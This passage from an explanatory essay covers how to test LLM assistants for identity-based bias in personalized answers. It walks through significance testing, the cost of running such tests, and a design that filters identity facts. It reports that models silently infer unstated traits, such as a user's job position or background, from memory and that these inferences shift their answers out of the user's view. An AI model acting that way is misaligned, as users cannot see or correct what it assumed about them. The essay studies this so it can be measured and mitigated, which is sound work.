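The two batches without the fact differ by three answers, which can only be chance. At rates near 90%, two such batches usually differ by at most about eight answers, so the gap of 19 between early school leavers and graduates is very unlikely to be chance.

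The tester can confirm this with a permutation test, which Jin and colleagues also use in a slightly different form. The tester mixes the 200 answers from the two versions, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and records the gap between the groups. About ten in 10,000 such splits would produce a gap of 19 or more, so the p-value is about 0.001. With ten answers per version instead of 100, the expected gap would be only two answers, and chance alone produces a gap of at least two about a quarter of the time.

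Answers without the fact are about as good as those for graduates, so the line about leaving school early makes the answers worse. If the graduates' figure had also fallen to 72, mentioning schooling at all would be the likely cause. In the visa question, however, changing "Iran" to "Norway" should change the answer, so testers should write down in advance which differences they want to see.

Testing all four facts on all five questions means 20 comparisons, and some may look significant by chance. Jin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0025. The invented result still meets that threshold. The tests would need about 4,500 answers. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, paid $107.60 for 395,200 answers from four versions of ChatGPT, so 4,500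 would have cost a little over a dollar. Those answers were single salary figures, however, and long medical answers would cost much more to produce and mark. Geiger and colleagues also found larger differences between model versions than between genders, so a company would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model.

The test should give the model the fact the same way the product does, because Weeber and colleagues found that stated facts, names and past conversations lead to different conclusions about bias. This is harder for outsiders, because deleting a line from ChatGPT's memory summary may not remove the chat it came from. They therefore need a separate account, in which nobody ever mentioned the fact, to test the version without it.

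### Combining the designs

A company can combine these designs. Its software could first apply Maryam's settings, then remove any remaining identity facts that don't change which answer is correct. The model would write the substance of the answer from what is left. A model could then adapt the wording for her without changing the meaning. The interface would list the facts the software passed on, with a control beside each.

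For the low iron result, the first step would use her allergy to leave nuts out of the dietary advice. The list of causes would be the same as her neighbor's. Because she has blocked her schooling, the second step could simplify the wording only if she asked. Under the answer she would see "Used: nut allergy". For the salary question, the model would receive the job, the city and her nine years of experience, but not her name or birthplace. For the visa question, it would state its assumption about her passport. If she had blocked her birthplace, it could still ask about passports, so she could get the right answer without changing her settings.

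Nobody has tested the whole sequence, but some evidence supports the firewall step. In a supplementary test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on common misconceptions, Zhang and colleagues found that their firewall cut the average difference between identities from 0.59 to 0.11 points while accuracy stayed at about 97%. The difference was already small without the firewall, and the test covered neither stored memories nor second-language speakers. The sequence would also need several model calls, while full memory needs one. A company could avoid some of those calls by adapting the wording only for users who want it.

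### What the combination still misses

The combination handles what Maryam has stated better than what a model guesses about her. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with an email requesting sick leave. A model could plausibly guess her position at work, though she hasn't mentioned it. If it does so while writing an answer, the software has no entry to filter or to show her.

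Removing the word "Iran" may leave stronger clues in place. Kantharuban and colleagues found that references to things associated with a racial group, such as a charity that mainly serves Black communities, consistently shifted recommendations, while dialect had little effect. A question about Persian New Year might therefore affect the answer more than Maryam's grammar does. Memory also adds clues. In the *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* pilot, attributes that participants had not disclosed could be inferred mostly when the agent had access to memory.

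Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences about themselves. They reacted with more curiosity than distress, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because they didn't want the system to have or use it. A company could add a similar display to the list of facts used. But the tool makes its own inferences about Maryam, so it wouldn't show her what her assistant assumed when it explained her blood test.

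Zhang and colleagues, whose annotators compared generic and personalized answers, write that systems shouldn't treat inferred attributes as reliable memories without verification and user control. Maryam can verify a guess about herself only if it is written out somewhere. Comparing the answers to her English with the answers to her neighbor's could show that the way she writes affects the answers she gets. It wouldn't show what the model inferred about her, so she would still have nothing to correct.
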